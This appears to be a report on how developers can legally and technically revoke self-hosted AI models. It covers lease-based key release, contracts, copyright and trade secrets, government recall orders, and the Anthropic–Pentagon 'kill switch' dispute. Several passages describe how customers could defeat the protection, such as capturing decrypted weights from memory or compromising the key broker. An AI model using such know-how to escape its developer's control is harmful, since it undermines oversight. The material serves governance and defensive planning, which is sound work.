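European courts may be less willing to accept a remote lock, even one that the contract permits. In October 2022 Germany's Federal Court of Justice struck down a clause in a finance company's standard terms for renting out electric-car batteries. The clause let the company remotely stop the battery from charging if it ended the rental because of a breach. The court held that this put drivers at an unreasonable disadvantage, because the lock made the car useless and drivers would have had to go to court to get it working again, whereas the owner normally has to sue to recover rented property.

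The drivers were consumers. German courts also review standard terms in contracts between businesses, but they usually give businesses less protection. The insurer would also lose less than the drivers did, since its servers would still run other models. But the court's concern about who has to sue applies to any remote lock, so a developer selling in Germany would be safer with an individually negotiated clause, which the review of standard terms doesn't cover.

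#### What the contract should contain

A developer that wants its technical revocation to be lawful in most of these places should probably include the following in the contract:

- the grounds for refusing a renewal, including a safety fault and an order from a public authority, neither of which is a breach by the customer
- a plain description of the lease, with its length, its grace period and what happens when it ends
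- separately signed consent to any shutdown command, with the name of the person who receives the notice
- the customer's right to retrieve its own data after the model stops
- a refund or replacement if the developer stops the model for reasons that aren't the customer's fault
- duties to delete, certify and allow audits that continue after the license ends

In Virginia the parties can't waive the self-help rules before a breach, but they can agree on terms that are better for the customer or forbid self-help. A bank that fears losing its model in a dispute might insist on a ban. The developer could accept that and still rely on leases, as long as it kept its right to refuse renewals.

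### Whether anybody owns the weights

A software license normally rests on copyright. The owner has the exclusive right to copy the program, and the license gives the customer permission to do so. If copyright doesn't protect the weights, the customer needs no permission to copy them, and the license binds the customer only as a contract.

American courts have not settled whether copyright protects weights, but there are two good reasons to think it doesn't. Copyright requires a human author, and *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* notes that this makes protection less likely for weights than for source code, which people write. Copyright also doesn't protect procedures, and Henderson and Lemley argue that courts could see weights as purely functional because they are in effect the procedure that turns an input into an output.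 A developer could claim authorship because its staff chose the training data, the design and the training goals, but those choices affect individual weights only indirectly.

Websites often act on copyright complaints without waiting for a court to rule on them. GitHub removed hundreds of repositories after Meta complained about the leaked LLaMA model in 2023, and Meta did not have to prove in court that it owned a copyright in the weights. A customer that refuses to delete its own copy of a model has more reason than GitHub to dispute the developer's copyright.

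The developer would still have its contract, but a contract binds only those who agreed to it. If the insurer's engineer gives the weights to a friend, the developer can't enforce the contract against the friend. Henderson and Lemley also point out that some American courts won't enforce a promise not to copy something that copyright law leaves free to copy, because they hold that federal copyright law overrides state contract law on that point. Other American courts disagree, so the result may depend on where the developer sues. The insurer's duties to pay, keep the weights confidential and allow an audit should be easier to enforce, because they go beyond a ban on copying.

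The US ban on breaking digital locks, part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), has a similar gap because it covers only locks on copyrighted works. An insurer that broke the encryption on its copy of the weights might not violate the ban if the weights have no copyright. Copyright does protect the developer's loading program and VM image, which are ordinary code, so an insurer that altered them to remove the license check would have a weaker legal position. But an insurer that captured the decrypted weights from memory and ran them in other software might not need to copy any of the developer's code. Henderson and Lemley conclude that the DMCA and the main federal law against computer hacking offer developers only limited help.

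Trade secret law is probably a better basis for a claim about a model the developer has never published. It doesn't require a human author. The information has to be valuable because it is secret, and the owner has to have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Encrypted delivery, attested hardware and confidentiality clauses would all be good evidence of this, so technical protection can help the developer win in court even after it fails. A company that knowingly received stolen weights could also be liable, even if it had signed no contract.

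Trade secret law also has limits. American law allows reverse engineering, which means working out how a lawfully acquired product functions, so the contract has to forbid it. Trade secret protection also ends once the secret is widely known. After weights have spread as widely as LLaMA's did, the developer can still pursue the person who leaked them but will have difficulty stopping strangers from using them.

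### Proving a breach on a closed network

The developer can't sue until it finds out that the insurer is still running the model. If the model runs on a closed network, the developer has to rely on a tip from an employee, an audit, or a published copy that a fingerprint can trace to the insurer. The key broker's log records only attempts to get the key, and a customer who has extracted the weights no longer requests it.

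The contract can reduce this problem by making the missing certificate a breach in itself. The developer then has to prove only that the deadline passed without a certificate, not that the model is running. If the insurer also refuses an audit, a judge is likely to count the refusal against it, and American courts can order a company to hand over documents and have its staff answer questions under oath. This works less well against a customer that is prepared to lie, and developers can't easily send auditors into a classified site even if the contract allows it.

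Licenses are harder to enforce against foreign customers. Courts in other countries decide for themselves whether to recognize a California judgment. Arbitration is often more useful because most countries have signed the New York Convention, a treaty under which their courts enforce foreign arbitration awards with few exceptions. But an order to delete files is harder to enforce than an order to pay money, because court officers cannot seize every copy.

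A government may be immune even if it signed the same contract as the insurer. In the United Kingdom, for example, a court can't issue an injunction against a foreign state unless that state has agreed in writing. The developer can ask for that agreement in the contract, along with a general waiver of immunity, and should do so before delivery, while the customer is still waiting for the model. Similarly, someone whose copyright the US government infringes can claim compensation in a special federal court but can't get an order to stop the use. The law therefore mostly offers money against governments, which is little help to a developer whose concern is a dangerous model.

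### Orders from public authorities

A government can also require a revocation that neither the developer nor the customer wants.

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US export-control directive covering two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to bar all foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, so it disabled both models for every customer. Anthropic understood the reason to be a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, and called the weaknesses found with it minor. It objected that such a narrow finding shouldn't lead to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

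According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Anthropic planned to start restoring access the next day.

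Anthropic could comply with the ban quickly because customers were using hosted models. If the insurer had been running Fable on its own machines, Anthropic would have had to refuse the next renewal and wait for the current lease to expire. With the weekly lease, the model could have run until 21 June, halfway through the ban, while an hourly lease would have stopped it the same evening. An air-gapped customer that had renewed a 45-day lease shortly before the ban might have kept running the model throughout. Anthropic also couldn't have known which of the insurer's employees were foreign nationals, so the insurer would have had to block their access.

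US export rules can apply to controlled technology after it has left the country, so the government could in principle have ordered the customers to stop using the model as well. A company that does business in the United States would probably obey, but a foreign ministry might not.

The ban ended after 18 days, so if Anthropic had required self-hosting customers to delete their copies, it would have had to deliver the weights again in July. Withholding the decryption key also makes encrypted copies unusable, and it is easy to reverse. The contract should therefore let the developer suspend a license for as long as an order lasts.

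Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model, one that can serve many different uses, to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Act's original timetable gave the Commission its enforcement powers over these models from August 2026. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

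The Act defines recall for AI systems, the finished products built on models, as getting the system back from its users, taking it out of service or disabling it. A model recall would presumably mean much the same. But the Commission sends its request to the provider, and a fine doesn't give the provider a way to reach the insurer's servers. A provider with leases could comply within days, but one that had published its weights could do little more than remove the download.

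National authorities in the EU can go further when an AI system poses a risk, because they can give orders to the companies using it as well as to its provider. An authority could order a European insurer to take its claims reader out of service. This is the most direct power over a self-hosted copy among these examples, but the authority has to know the copy exists. The Act exempts systems that serve only military, defense or national security purposes, so this power doesn't cover many of the air-gapped customers that a developer can't reach by technical means.

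California has tried to make developers enforce a labeling rule through their licenses. Its AI Transparency Act, as passed in 2024, requires hidden labels in AI-generated images, video and audio. A developer that learns a licensee has altered a system so that it can no longer add the labels must revoke the license within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. Henderson and Lemley cite the Act as an example of lawmakers relying on licenses that may not be enforceable.

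A developer can formally revoke the license within 96 hours by sending a letter, but the software will stop that quickly only if its lease is shorter than four days or the customer complies.

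## Carrying out a revocation, and what it achieves with each kind of customer

A developer can meet a deadline such as California's 96 hours only if it already knows who may order a stop, which keys to disable and which machines hold leases. It can rehearse nearly all of the process before any dispute begins.

### From the decision to the record

The developer first decides how much to stop. If the insurer hasn't paid, the developer needs to stop only the insurer's copies. If one version of the model has a dangerous fault, it has to stop that version at every customer and leave other versions running. If somebody has broken into the developer's key service, it may have to stop every copy. The developer can make these distinctions only if it has given each customer a separate key for each version. For 200 customers and three versions, that means 600 keys of 32 bytes, or about 19 kilobytes,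 so the developer doesn't need to share keys to save storage. Blocking a VM image is less precise, because it cuts off every customer who runs that image.

The next step is to stop releasing keys. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* lists this as emergency disablement and requires a documented authority, an audit record and a recovery procedure. The developer should write down who may give the order, ideally two people together, with deputies for nights and holidays. It needs a recovery procedure because the order may be a mistake or may be temporary, like the US export controls on Claude Fable 5, which ended after 18 days. Restarting can be harder than stopping, because if the insurer has updated its servers' firmware in the meantime, their evidence has changed and the developer has to approve the new values before the broker releases the key.

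When to tell the customer depends on the reason for the revocation. In a safety case, the developer should disable the key first and phone afterwards, because a customer warned in advance could start spare VMs or collect more answers to train a replacement. In a dispute over fees, the contract may require 30 days' notice, and refusing keys during that time could be a breach. The developer can still prevent the customer from starting spare VMs if the broker releases the key only to the insurer's four registered servers, for one VM each.

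VMs that are already running stop when their leases end, or sooner if the customer has agreed to a shutdown command. Confirming this is harder, because a stopped server and one that the insurer has disconnected both send nothing. The broker's log helps because it shows when each server last renewed its lease. If that was noon on 1 June, the weekly lease and its grace period end at noon on 10 June. The developer can rely on that deadline without contacting the site, as long as the TEE hasn't been compromised. The lease agent could also send a signed message after erasing the key and the weights, but a missing message wouldn't prove a breach, because a firewall may have blocked it.

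Some customers can't stop using a model quickly even if they want to. In March 2026 the Pentagon gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Civilian agencies moved much faster. The government's personnel office blocked Claude on the day of the president's order, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week.

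Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains why the military needed longer. A source close to Palantir, the company that hosts Claude on classified networks, said that swapping one model for another is simple. The slow part is disconnecting the systems built around the model and getting security approval for its replacement. Staff also have to learn the new model's typical mistakes. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, worries that people will over-rely on the replacement at first.

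A safety revocation that makes the insurer's staff switch to an unfamiliar model within days therefore creates its own risk. If the fault is mild, the developer could grant a final lease with a fixed end date and let the replacement run alongside the old model until then. If the fault can cause serious injury, the insurer will have to read claims by hand for a while.

The last step is to record what the revocation reached. For the insurer, whose copies are all encrypted, the record on 11 June might look like this:

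| Copy | State | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Servers 1 to 3 | Stopped | Signed message from each lease agent |
| Server 4 | Stopped by noon on 10 June at the latest | Time of the last renewal |
| Backup at the second site | Unusable without the key | Broker's policy |
| Weights copied from memory before 10 June | Unknown | None |
| Model trained on the answers | Unknown | None |

The engineer's forgotten copy isn't in the record because the developer doesn't know about it, but it is useless too, since it needs the same key. A developer might be tempted to leave out the last two rows, but that would make the revocation look complete, much as the inventory looked complete without the engineer's test machine.

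### A drill before the real thing

NVIDIA's acceptance tests include most of what a revocation drill needs, although NVIDIA doesn't describe such a drill. For each test, NVIDIA lists the expected result and the evidence to keep. One test releases a harmless sample key to an approved VM. A drill can also use a sample key, so that a failure doesn't expose the real model.

NVIDIA's runbook, its instructions for operators, covers emergency disablement as well as events such as reboots, certificate changes and key service outages. The table lists four of NVIDIA's tests and adds four that a developer would need for revocation.

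| Test | Expected result | Evidence to keep | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable the model's key and restart the VM | Decryption fails during startup | Refusal with key and policy version, startup error | NVIDIA |
| Start an altered VM image | No key | Refusal that identifies the wrong measurement | NVIDIA |
| Make the key service unavailable and start the VM | Model doesn't start, and staff see a useful error | Error type, key and request number | NVIDIA |
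| Replace the key for a new version of the model | Old key no longer available | New measurements and audit record | NVIDIA |
| Disable the key while the model is running | Model stops when its lease ends | Last renewal, time of the last answer | Added |
| Disable one customer's key | Another customer's VM still starts | Both entries in the broker's log | Added |
| Call the customer's named contact at night | Somebody answers who can stop the servers | Time of the call and the reply | Added |
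| Enable the key again | Approved VM starts | Time from the order to the first answer | Added |

The test on a running model is the most important addition. It takes up to an hour with an hourly lease and up to nine days with the weekly one. Shortening the lease for the drill would mean testing a setting that the developer's customers don't use. One full-length test on a spare server would avoid this.

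Because a drill needs a cooperative customer, it can reveal mistakes in keys, policies and telephone numbers but not how well the protection would hold up if the insurer's staff opened a server.

### Mechanisms and customers

The table assumes the developer revokes the insurer's access on 1 June and nobody has extracted the weights by then. Each cell gives the time to stop, then the copies the revocation reaches. "Readable" means the weights are stored on disk unencrypted.

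| Mechanism | Customer complies | Customer is offline | Customer refuses | Customer attacks the protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract only, readable weights | Hours to days; the copies it finds | After the letter reaches its staff; the copies they find | When it obeys a court, if ever; perhaps none | No protection to attack |
| License file ending 31 December, readable weights | Hours to days; the copies it finds | 31 December; copies run with the licensed loader | 31 December; copies run with the licensed loader | Never; none |
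| Daily lease from the developer's license server, readable weights | Up to 24 hours; copies run with the licensed loader | Up to 24 hours; same copies | Up to 24 hours; same copies | Never; none |
| Encrypted weights, key released at startup | Hours; all | Next restart; all | Next restart, perhaps more than a year away; all | Never, if it extracts the weights before the restart |
| Encrypted weights, weekly lease on the key | Hours; all | Up to 9 days; all | Up to 9 days; all | Never, if it extracts the weights within those 9 days |
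| Encrypted weights, hourly lease on the key | Up to 1 hour; all | Up to 1 hour; all | Up to 1 hour; all | Never, if it extracts the weights within the hour |
| Encrypted weights, 45-day lease renewed by courier | Hours; all | Up to 45 days; all | Up to 45 days; all | Never, if it extracts the weights within 45 days |

Key-locked networks have no row because a lock without a lease gives the developer nothing to withdraw.

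The offline column covers two kinds of customer. A customer that normally has a connection can use a daily or hourly lease, but if it loses the connection, the model stops when the lease expires, even though the customer may have done nothing wrong. An air-gapped customer can't use these leases, so only the license file and courier rows apply to it. The 45 days apply to automatic shutoff, but if the developer can reach the site's staff by telephone and they cooperate, the staff can switch the model off the same day.

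If the broker checks only at startup, a customer that refuses to restart can keep running a model for a long time. Suppose each of the insurer's four servers crashes at random, once a year on average, and the insurer postpones every planned reboot. Each server then has a 37% chance of running for a full year without a crash, and the chance that at least one of the four does so is 1 − 0.63^4, or about 84%. A developer that relies on restarts would therefore probably wait more than a year for the last server to stop, although the insurer would lose capacity as the others crashed.

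A lease limits the time the insurer has for an attack, so the attack column is less discouraging than the word "never" suggests. Once the lease agent has erased the key and the weights, the insurer has only encrypted files, and the broker refuses its requests. If the insurer starts looking for equipment and experts on the day it learns of the revocation, the weekly lease gives it at most nine days. With readable weights on a disk, there is no deadline, because the insurer can copy the file at any time.

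A short lease therefore helps most against a customer that decides to attack only after the developer has cut it off, and does nothing about one that has already extracted the weights. The developer can't tell these customers apart when it revokes access, so it should plan for both, even if the second kind is rare.

### Claude on classified networks

The fullest public record of what a developer can do after delivery comes from the lawsuits over the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Since March 2025 the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a group of models for national security users, through Anthropic's partner companies. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's role was limited to providing the model. It couldn't see what military users asked. One safeguard recorded a risk score for each prompt, but it couldn't block anything,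 and Anthropic couldn't see the scores. Anthropic had forbidden using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, but it could enforce these limits only through the contract.

This fits Anthropic's statement to the appeals court in Washington in April 2026, reported by Miller and Swift, that it has no "kill switch". Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, had already told a lower court that Anthropic's staff can't log in to a military system to change or disable a model. He added that any update needs the approval of the government and its cloud provider, according to *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War*.

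In a declaration on 17 March, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of research, called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leadership would alter Claude or even shut it off before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, dropped this claim and discussed only the risk that Anthropic might tamper with future versions. S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon* reports that at a hearing that month, the government's lawyer didn't dispute that Anthropic can't alter a deployed Claude. The government had a strong interest in showing that Anthropic could shut Claude off, so its decision to drop the argument supports Anthropic's account much more strongly than Anthropic's own filings do.

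The dispute then moved to the next version of the model. At the appeals court's hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said it didn't really matter whether one looked at the current model or the one the Pentagon would need three months later, because AI would be "totally different" by then (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)). In September his court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority relied partly on Anthropic's statement that it builds restrictions into Claude.

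A month earlier, the California court had found that the Pentagon's parallel label, which rests on a different law, was illegal. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the Washington court for a rehearing, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

A developer that delivers a model without a lease can train refusals into the weights before delivery, and these refusals work without any connection. It can also withhold or change the next version, but it can't stop the version the customer already has. According to the California court, a deployed Claude model doesn't change on its own, and Anthropic can only replace it with a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving.

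Katsas's remark suggests that withholding the next version could still put real pressure on a customer that always needs the best model. But the Pentagon's reaction shows that a customer may object to even this indirect influence. It wanted Anthropic out of its systems even though the government had conceded that nobody at Anthropic could turn Claude off.

### What it costs to hold the switch

A developer that can stop its customers' models can also stop them by accident. Makers of engineering software have already had this problem. On 18 May 2025, a ransomware attack hit MathWorks, which makes MATLAB. MathWorks (2025) confirmed the attack and said that some of its customers' online applications had become unavailable. SecurityWeek reported that the affected systems included the company's licensing services. The Record reported that about 6,500 colleges and universities use MathWorks products.

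MATLAB had in effect required MathWorks' license servers by default for about five years, so users around the world had trouble starting the program after the May 2025 ransomware attack (SciVision's *Mathworks / Matlab ransomware May 2025* (2025)). Western Washington University's *RESOLVED* (2025) logged the outage from 20 May until service returned on 27 May. MathWorks' License Center, where customers manage their licenses, came back in stages and was not fully restored until 5 June, 18 days after the attack (MathWorks' *May 2025 Ransomware Attack* (2025)).

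If the insurer's key broker had failed on 18 May and stayed down for as long as the License Center did, the weekly lease would have stopped the model on 26 or 27 May and kept it off for nine or ten days. An hourly lease would have stopped it on the first day. If the servers had checked for a key only at startup, the model would have kept running, but any server that crashed would have stayed down.

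Honest customers also learn to get around the protection during such outages. Jones, a reporter for The Register, quoted a MATLAB user with a valid license who used a pirated copy because MathWorks couldn't deliver the service he had paid for. An insurer whose engineers have found a way to run the model during an outage could use the same method after a revocation.

The developer could prepare a signed emergency extension that adds two weeks to every lease and store the signing key offline, away from systems attackers are likely to reach. The extension should leave out customers whose access the developer has already revoked. Otherwise anyone who stole the extension could undo those revocations, and a refusing customer would have a reason to hope for an outage.

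#### The broker as a target

An attacker who controls the broker can do more harm than the MathWorks attacker apparently did. He could refuse every renewal and demand money from the developer while 200 customers lose their models. Or he could approve his own machine and have the broker send it the key, which would give him the weights if he also had one of the encrypted copies on customers' disks. A hardware security module would keep him from copying the key directly, but it wouldn't necessarily stop him from ordering the key's release through the normal channel.

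Limits on policy changes reduce the damage an attacker can do, but they also slow the response to a real emergency. If the broker let staff disable at most five customers an hour without further approval, an attacker with one stolen account could do little before somebody noticed. But recalling a dangerous version from all 200 customers would take 40 hours unless the person who can give that approval answered the phone. This is another reason to call the responsible people at night during a drill.

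#### Customers who won't buy it

Governments can also misuse a switch by ordering a developer to use it. The US export directive of June 2026 applied to hosted models, but a similar order could reach self-hosted ones through their leases. A foreign bank that runs a model in its own building partly to be independent of American companies would gain less independence if an American company had to renew the model's lease every week.

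Some buyers want a guarantee that the developer can't revoke their use. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for US federal agencies, proposed a contract clause that would give the government an irrevocable license to use AI for "any lawful government purpose", according to Cloud Publica (2026), a website that urged readers to object. The software could still have a lease under such a clause, but a developer that refused to renew it would be breaking its contract.

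A powerful customer may also forbid a developer to cut off service. When the Pentagon dropped Claude, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Anthropic would continue its services for up to six months, and President Trump threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it didn't help during the phase-out. If Anthropic had had a working off switch, using it in those months could have been very risky.

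A cautious buyer might still accept a limited switch. The contract could restrict refusals to a few grounds, and an independent company could run the broker and check that one of those grounds applies. The lease could also be long enough for the buyer to go to court before the model stops. Each concession would slow a safety revocation, and a month-long lease might rule out a quick one.

### When stopping most copies is enough

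For unpaid licenses, a partial revocation is usually enough. If five of 200 customers paying equal fees stop paying but keep using the model, the developer loses 2.5% of its income from the model and can sue all five. The switch is also useful when nobody resists, because it cuts off customers who forget that their license has ended.

Recalling a faulty version works well even if some installations keep running it for a while, because the harm grows with use. Suppose each of the 200 installations reads 20,000 claims a month and a fault makes the model wrongly reject one claim in a thousand. The developer recalls the version on 1 June. Of the installations, 170 have weekly leases, 25 are air-gapped with 45-day leases, and five have only a license file that expires on 31 December. The table assumes the worst case, in which every customer keeps running the model until its lease or license expires.

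| Installations | Longest time to stop | Wrong rejections after the recall |
|---|---|---|
| 170 with weekly leases | 9 days | 1,020 |
| 25 with 45-day leases | 45 days | 750 |
| 5 with license files | 213 days | 710 |
| All 200 with the recall | 213 days | 2,480 |
| All 200 if they had kept running until 31 December | 213 days | 28,400 |

The recall prevents about 91% of the wrong rejections. The five installations with license files cause nearly as many wrong rejections as the 25 air-gapped ones, so the developer's staff should call those five first. Most customers would probably switch off a model that makes costly mistakes as soon as they heard, in which case a few phone calls would save more than shorter leases.

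This reasoning fails when a hostile customer has a dangerous model. If the developer stops 199 of 200 installations (99.5%) but the hostile customer's is the one still running, the danger may be almost unchanged, because stopping the others doesn't make that customer any less capable. The other customers also lose a useful model.

Speed still matters while the attack on the TEE is under way, because an hourly lease might end before the attacker has the weights. Once the attacker has them, the developer can no longer switch the model off. But it can tell the authorities which model is missing, what it can do, where it was last running and what hardware a copy needs. Police or an intelligence service could then search the site or look for purchases of suitable servers.
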